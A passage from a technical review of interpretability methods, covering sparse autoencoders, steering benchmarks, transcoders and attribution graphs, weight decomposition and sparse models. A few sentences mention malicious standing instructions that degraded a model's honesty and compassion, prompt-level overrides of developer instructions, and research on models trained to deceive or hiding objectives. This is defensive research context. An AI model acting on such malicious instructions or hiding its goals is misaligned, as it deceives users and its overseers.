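Arad, Mueller and Belinkov proposed another explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025). Most latents either respond to a concept in the input or promote it in the output, and only a few do both. A description based on the texts that activate a latent therefore reveals little about its effect on the output. When they kept only latents with a strong effect on the output, steering with those latents scored highest among methods that edit hidden vectors when applied at one layer of Gemma-2-9B. At another layer, it reached 90.7% of the best score.

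A later test was less favourable to the output filter. *From Input to Output* (2026) compared ways of discarding unpromising latents on 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma-2-2B. It tested a new filter that uses descriptions of both what activates a latent and how the latent affects the output. The average score with this filter was 23.2% higher than with no filter and 30.5% higher than with the output filter, which implies that the output filter did about 6% worse than no filter. Even the new filter only raised the average from 0.14 to about 0.17, while prompting scored 0.73 at the same layer in AxBench.

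Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give the strongest reply to AxBench in *Steering LLMs?*. They took posts that users of 11 Stack Exchange forums had tagged with topics such as "baseball", and searched for the latents that best matched any of the tags. They dropped rare tags and latents with little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best tag-latent pairs. Some of these matches could be due to chance, so the most important step was to set each chosen latent to a high value while Gemma-2-9B answered 20 instructions, and check whether the topic appeared.

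On several forums, the latents scored close to LoRA's result in AxBench, but below prompting. Removing the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference, so most of the gain came from matching latents to labelled data.

The comparison with LoRA favors the latents. AxBench required steering towards particular concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen could discard any topic that lacked a good latent. They also took LoRA's score from AxBench instead of finetuning a model on their own topics, which were probably easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. Tuning the steering strength probably explains little of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen say AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept. The result shows that a dictionary contains some latents that steer well, but it may not contain one for the specific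 concept someone wants to steer towards.

All these comparisons use Gemma 2, a 2024 model, so their results may not hold for newer models. Steering in general does work on some newer models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), malicious standing instructions lowered the honesty score of Qwen3.6-27B from 94 to 31 and its compassion score from 83 to 20. Three steering methods restored both traits, although one of them made the text incoherent at high strengths. An attacker who controls the prompt can override a developer's instructions but not an edit to the hidden vectors, and AxBench does not measure this advantage of steering. The best layers were halfway through Qwen but 29% to 40% of the way through Llama-3.3-70B, so they have to be found separately for each model.

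### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

After the experiment on harmful intent, Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They also cited the results of AxBench, of the study of 113 tasks, and of a study in which latents did poorly at removing dangerous knowledge from a model. They argued that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simpler methods. They suspected the field had invested too much in them. They planned to work instead on comparing versions of a model, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on models that reason at length before answering.

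The team did not abandon the method, and Google released *Gemma Scope 2* later that year. The team also found latents useful for debugging data, having used them to discover quickly that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in a bracket. It removed these differences before comparing the probes, which may have helped the ordinary probes more than the latent-based ones.

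Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the probing experiments tested a different claim. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that work better on new data, because a classifier that relies on only a few concepts may not generalise better. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied that the decision was based on many failed applications and on known flaws such as absorption. He added that such a large gap suggested the dictionary had not learned the right concepts.

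I think Marks is right that one experiment of this kind can't show what is wrong with a dictionary. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, or its concept may differ slightly from the benchmark's. A commenter in the same discussion suggested using latents to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, because the model's version of the concept would matter more there. But the reason for the gap doesn't matter to someone who only needs a detector.

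Marks sees more promise in removing a concept when no labelled data isolates it. In the earlier example of a profession probe that partly detects gender, a person could identify the gender latents from their descriptions and switch them off without any gender labels. However, deleting gendered words also worked well on the dataset used to demonstrate this. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise often, since developers could usually create the missing data.

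### Finding concepts nobody named

Training a probe requires naming a concept first, but a dictionary provides candidate concepts without this step. Peng and colleagues argue that this difference explains the conflicting results. The negative results come from tasks that specify the concept in advance, while the clearest positive ones come from tasks that require finding it.

In one of their examples, Movva and colleagues (2025) studied what makes people click on news headlines. They trained a sparse autoencoder on vectors representing whole headlines, picked the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protest get more clicks". This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling, counting phrases, or using the original vectors without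 an autoencoder. People also rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Using a method closely related to sparse autoencoders, they found that a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. Editing the latents confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. They could have trained a probe for "rabbit", but only if they had already suspected that the model was planning ahead.

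Unreliable latents do less harm in discovery than in detection. A latent for protest that misses half of the headlines about protest is a poor detector, but it can still lead researchers to the hypothesis that protest is related to clicks. They can then label the headlines directly and test the hypothesis without the latent. This step is essential because, if they test 10,000 latents unrelated to clicks, about 500 will pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance.

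The evidence for discovery is encouraging but limited. Movva also co-wrote *Position*, and the headline study is evidence about headlines more than about a language model's computation. Simpler methods can sometimes make the same discoveries. In a dataset of human and AI writing, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one of the most useful latents was for punctuation. The AI texts turned out to be more likely to end in a full stop. An ordinary probe run over 2.8 million tokens of other text revealed the same flaw. Marks mentions an exercise in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective, and searching the training data by meaning proved a good alternative to using latents.

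Dictionaries lack latents for many rarer concepts, so finding no latent for deception is weak evidence that the model has no concept of deception.

### Choosing a tool

If a concept has a name and labelled examples, the best starting point for detecting it is a logistic regression or a difference of means on the raw hidden vectors. Latents are worth adding only if they improve results on validation data, and any probe needs testing on other languages and sources. A prompt is the first choice for changing behaviour. Where users can override the prompt, finetuning or a direction trained for steering, such as ReFT-r1's, is likely to work better than the weights of a probe.

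When no labeled examples exist, generating some is often the cheapest option. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each text that a language model wrote, so 144 examples would cost less than one cent. Asking a language model whether the concept is present also worked well in AxBench, but requires a separate query for every text, whereas a probe uses vectors that the model already computes. Picking a latent by its description was much less accurate. This method makes most sense when the concept always occurs together with another and nobody can write examples that separate them. Even then, it is worth checking by hand some texts on which the latent does not activate.

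For an unknown concept, a dictionary is a reasonable place to start, alongside methods that need less compute, such as clustering or asking a language model for hypotheses. The researcher ranks the latents by how well they predict the behaviour, reads examples of strong and weak activations, and tests the best candidates on new data. Once a candidate has a name and has passed that test, the researcher can label examples and train an ordinary probe to monitor the concept.

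## Making the computation or the model itself sparse

A dictionary for one layer can show that a model represents Texas there, but not how the model got from "Dallas" to Texas or what later layers do with the result. To follow the computation, researchers have replaced a model's MLPs with sparse approximations, split its weights into small components, and trained new models that are sparse from the start. The approximations work on commercial models but miss much of what those models compute. Models trained to be sparse are much easier to follow, but so far they are small and need a lot of compute for what they can do.

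### Transcoders

Suppose researchers train one sparse autoencoder on the vectors that enter an MLP and another on the vectors that leave it. A latent in the first affects a latent in the second through thousands of neurons. Because each neuron applies a nonlinear function, the size of the effect depends on the rest of the text.

A transcoder gets around this by imitating the MLP. It has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder, and it too may use only a few latents at a time, but it has a different training target. If x is the vector that enters the MLP and y the vector that leaves it, training minimises

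- sparse autoencoder: ‖y − ŷ‖², where ŷ is computed from y
- transcoder: ‖y − ŷ‖², where ŷ is computed from x.

Each transcoder latent has an input direction e, whose dot product with x determines how active the latent is, and an output direction d, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. The link from latent i to latent j in a later layer has weight eⱼ · dᵢ, ignoring layer normalisation and any route through attention. If dᵢ is (0.6, 0.8) and eⱼ is (1, 0.5), the weight is 1.0, so an activation of 3 in latent i raises the input to latent j by 3, whatever the input text.

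These weights are only partly interpretable. Most pairs of directions overlap a little, so nearly every pair of latents has a nonzero weight, even if they are never active on the same text. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that the weights were often harder to interpret than the links active on a single prompt, but they still used the weights to work out how a model adds small numbers.

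Korznikov and colleagues tested the change of target on their sparse model of children's stories, in which each active neuron adds a known vector to the stream. They gave a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. On average, the true vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the transcoder's closest output direction and 0.47 with the sparse autoencoder's. The transcoder's average is still far below 1, the value for an exact match, even though the test favours it. Its equations have the same form as those of the layer it imitates, which would not be the case if it were imitating an ordinary MLP.

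### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent can add to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. The estimate for layer 3, for example, is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃,

where a₁ holds the activations of the latents in layer 1 and D₁₃ their output directions for layer 3. If several layers in a row strengthen the same feature, one latent can do the work of several, which makes the resulting diagrams simpler.

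When the transcoder's estimates replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure. Errors build up from layer to layer, and a replacement that predicts a different token on half of these prompts is a poor basis for explaining the original model.

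They therefore built a corrected version for each prompt. It keeps the original model's attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, and adds the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's estimate at every layer and token, so its output exactly matches the original model's. The input to each latent is then a sum of contributions from earlier latents, the prompt's tokens and the corrections. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows and the corrections as error nodes.

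Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, but it often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers then group latents with similar meanings by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method, using 30 million latents, to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas latents also promote "Austin" more directly.

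The researchers checked the graph by editing the original model. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly affected the latents for naming a capital. When they replaced the Texas latents with California latents taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California.

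Other groups have since applied the method to open models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, describes software that supports Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B and a small Llama model.

### What the error nodes conceal

An error node has no incoming arrows, so the graph does not show what produced it. The node may contain a feature that the transcoder lacks or represents badly, or a computation that the transcoder gets wrong, and the graph cannot distinguish these. Suppose the input to a latent that promotes "Austin" is 6, of which 3 comes from Texas latents, 1 from latents for capitals and 2 from error nodes. The graph would then leave a third of the input unexplained.

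The error nodes add back whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so the corrected version always reproduces the model's output, however bad the transcoder is. Even a transcoder that always returned zero would give an exact match, because the error nodes would contain the MLPs' entire output. The match is therefore no evidence for the explanation, which has to be tested by editing the original model.

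A graph can also be misleading where the errors are small. Suppose a model derives B from A in layer 2 and C from B in layer 3. If the three always occur together, a single cross-layer latent for A could supply the outputs of all three layers. The sparsity penalty depends on the combined length of a latent's output directions. If each output has length 1, one latent with all three has a combined length of √3, or about 1.7, while three separate latents have a total length of 3. Training can therefore favour the single latent, which gives the right outputs but leaves out the step through B.

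When the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns through pairs of interacting latents.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they say that even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

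### Splitting the weights

Transcoders approximate what the weights do with a different, much wider network. Parameter decomposition instead divides the model's own weight matrices into parts, which avoids having to guess what kind of network would make a good imitation. The approach began with small artificial networks, in work such as *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Recent versions write each matrix W as a sum of simple components:

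W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Component i multiplies its output direction uᵢ by the dot product of vᵢ with the incoming vector. If that vector is perpendicular to vᵢ, the component contributes nothing, so deleting it for that token has no effect. The method searches for a set of components of which only a few are needed for each token. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate features in superposition.

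In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) scaled this up to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Their method, VPD, trains a second network to estimate how much each component matters for each token. During training, VPD weakens or removes many combinations of the components judged unimportant, some chosen at random and some chosen to do as much damage as possible. The model's predictions should change little under any of these combinations.

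Without this requirement, a decomposition could be a lookup table, with one component for each training text that reproduces the right answer for that text alone. The table would work with all the other components switched off, but it would fail once some of them were partly on. The requirement also discourages feature splitting. As the number of available components varied from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used more latents the more they had.

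In the main decomposition, about 10,000 components were in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. Keeping only those raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training. That is a large drop in ability, though a 16-million-latent dictionary that replaced just one layer of GPT-4 did slightly worse by this measure.

The decomposition also covers attention. One pair of components makes tokens attend to the tokens just before them. The pair works across several attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer), so someone examining one head at a time would see only part of it.

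The main weakness is that some combinations of supposedly unimportant components still matter a great deal. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination, the model's predictions had changed by a KL divergence of 0.83, where zero means no change, and after 160 steps by 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring resistance to every combination may be too strict, because an adversary can add up many tiny effects that never matter in practice, but they don't know how much resistance is enough.

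The researchers also edited the model by changing the output direction of one component, which made it complete emoticons with "o", as in a surprised face. Ordinary finetuning on 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects, even though the researchers had picked a task that suited their method.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied the approach to larger models by training each matrix's components to reproduce that matrix's output. Each component is active only when a matching sparse latent for the residual stream is active. They decomposed all 72 weight matrices in the layers of GPT-2 small, and single matrices in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. Qwen-3-8B is the largest model on which anyone has shown the approach, but they decomposed only one attention matrix out of the hundreds of matrices in the model.

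In a test of whether the components had clear meanings, a language model saw four texts that activated one component and a fifth that activated another, and had to pick the odd one out. On the Qwen matrix, it was right 57% of the time with the new method and 22% with VPD, compared with 20% for guessing. With the new method, removing chosen components also changed the intended features much more selectively than removing random ones, which was not the case with VPD.

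In getting these results, Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects on their scores. That requirement was the safeguard against lookup tables. Without it, a component with a clear meaning is less certain to be a separate part of the model's computation. Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder is a special case of their framework. The transcoder scored 60% on the same Qwen test, so the two approaches are more similar than they first appear.

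### Training with sparse weights

In a model with sparse weights, most connections are missing regardless of the input. This limits how many residual-stream coordinates a neuron can read from or write to, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons and coordinates. A model with sparse activations can have all its connections, but only a few of its neurons are active on a given token, which limits how many can contribute to the computation on that token.

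In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models with mostly zero weights on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations, but more mildly, allowing one in four to be nonzero.

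The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of units and connections, called a circuit, that could still do the task with every other unit fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task, so the model relied on that circuit.

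The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. That value determines the closing mark.

The researchers used a circuit for nested lists to predict a mistake the model would make. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. A long list should lower the average, and the model did often close long nested lists with too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Few explanations of a transformer's internals have passed this kind of test, which is the most demanding of the six levels of evidence.

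*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined single weights instead of circuits. It found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save them little work. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it more capable and its circuits easier to interpret, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method ever to produce a frontier model.

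Sparse weights did not remove polysemantic units entirely either. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, which they had chosen because they seemed simple, and each took about a day.

### Training with sparse activations

Korznikov and colleagues' model, which they later compressed to study polysemanticity, uses sparse activations instead of sparse weights. At most eight neurons per layer can be active on a token, but each neuron connects to all 256 coordinates of the residual stream.

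Besides having neurons that are easier to label, the model has small circuits. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its usual probability when all other MLP neurons were set to zero. When Korznikov and colleagues instead removed those 11, "eat" kept a fifth of its probability, so other neurons can partly compensate for their loss. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reach 95%, and the median over these examples was 12.

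The cost is extra width. The researchers trained 35 models with different widths and limits on active neurons, and found that

loss ≈ 1.70 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where M is the number of neurons per stream dimension and K the number allowed to be active. Cutting K from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or about 1.03. Making up for this takes about 2.3 times as many neurons. That is cheap compared with the cost of sparse weights, but very wide layers have problems of their own. At the greatest width and lowest K, 23% of neurons were almost never active.

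All 35 models have five layers and were trained only on simple children's stories, so the formula may not hold for models trained on ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues tried the same idea earlier and failed, which suggests that limiting activations is not always enough. Nobody has shown how wide a large model would need to be.

### What each approach leaves unexplained

| Approach | Largest demonstration | Main gaps |
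|---|---|---|
| Transcoders | All MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku | Whatever the error nodes contain; in the original graphs, also the reasons for attention patterns |
| Splitting the weights | All layers of GPT-2 small; one matrix of Qwen-3-8B | How components interact inside neurons |
| Sparse weights | Tens of millions of nonzero weights, trained on code | Units that still mix concepts; whether dense models work the same way |
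| Sparse activations | Five layers, trained on children's stories | Attention, which stays dense; whether dense models work the same way |

With transcoders, researchers can see how much of a latent's input comes from error nodes. Weight splitting also leaves something unexplained, but the gap is harder to notice because in VPD the components and a small remainder always add up to the original weights. If one component adds 2 to a ReLU neuron's input and another subtracts 3, the neuron outputs 0, although the first component alone would have made it output 2. A list of the active components does not explain this interaction, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could compute the model's output from their graphs alone.

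Researchers can inspect every connection a sparse model uses, so it has no such hidden remainder. But what they learn from it is hard to apply to the dense models that people use. Gao and colleagues tried to link the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate each layer's activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer models. Anything a bridge fails to translate also remains unexplained, much like the contents of an error node.
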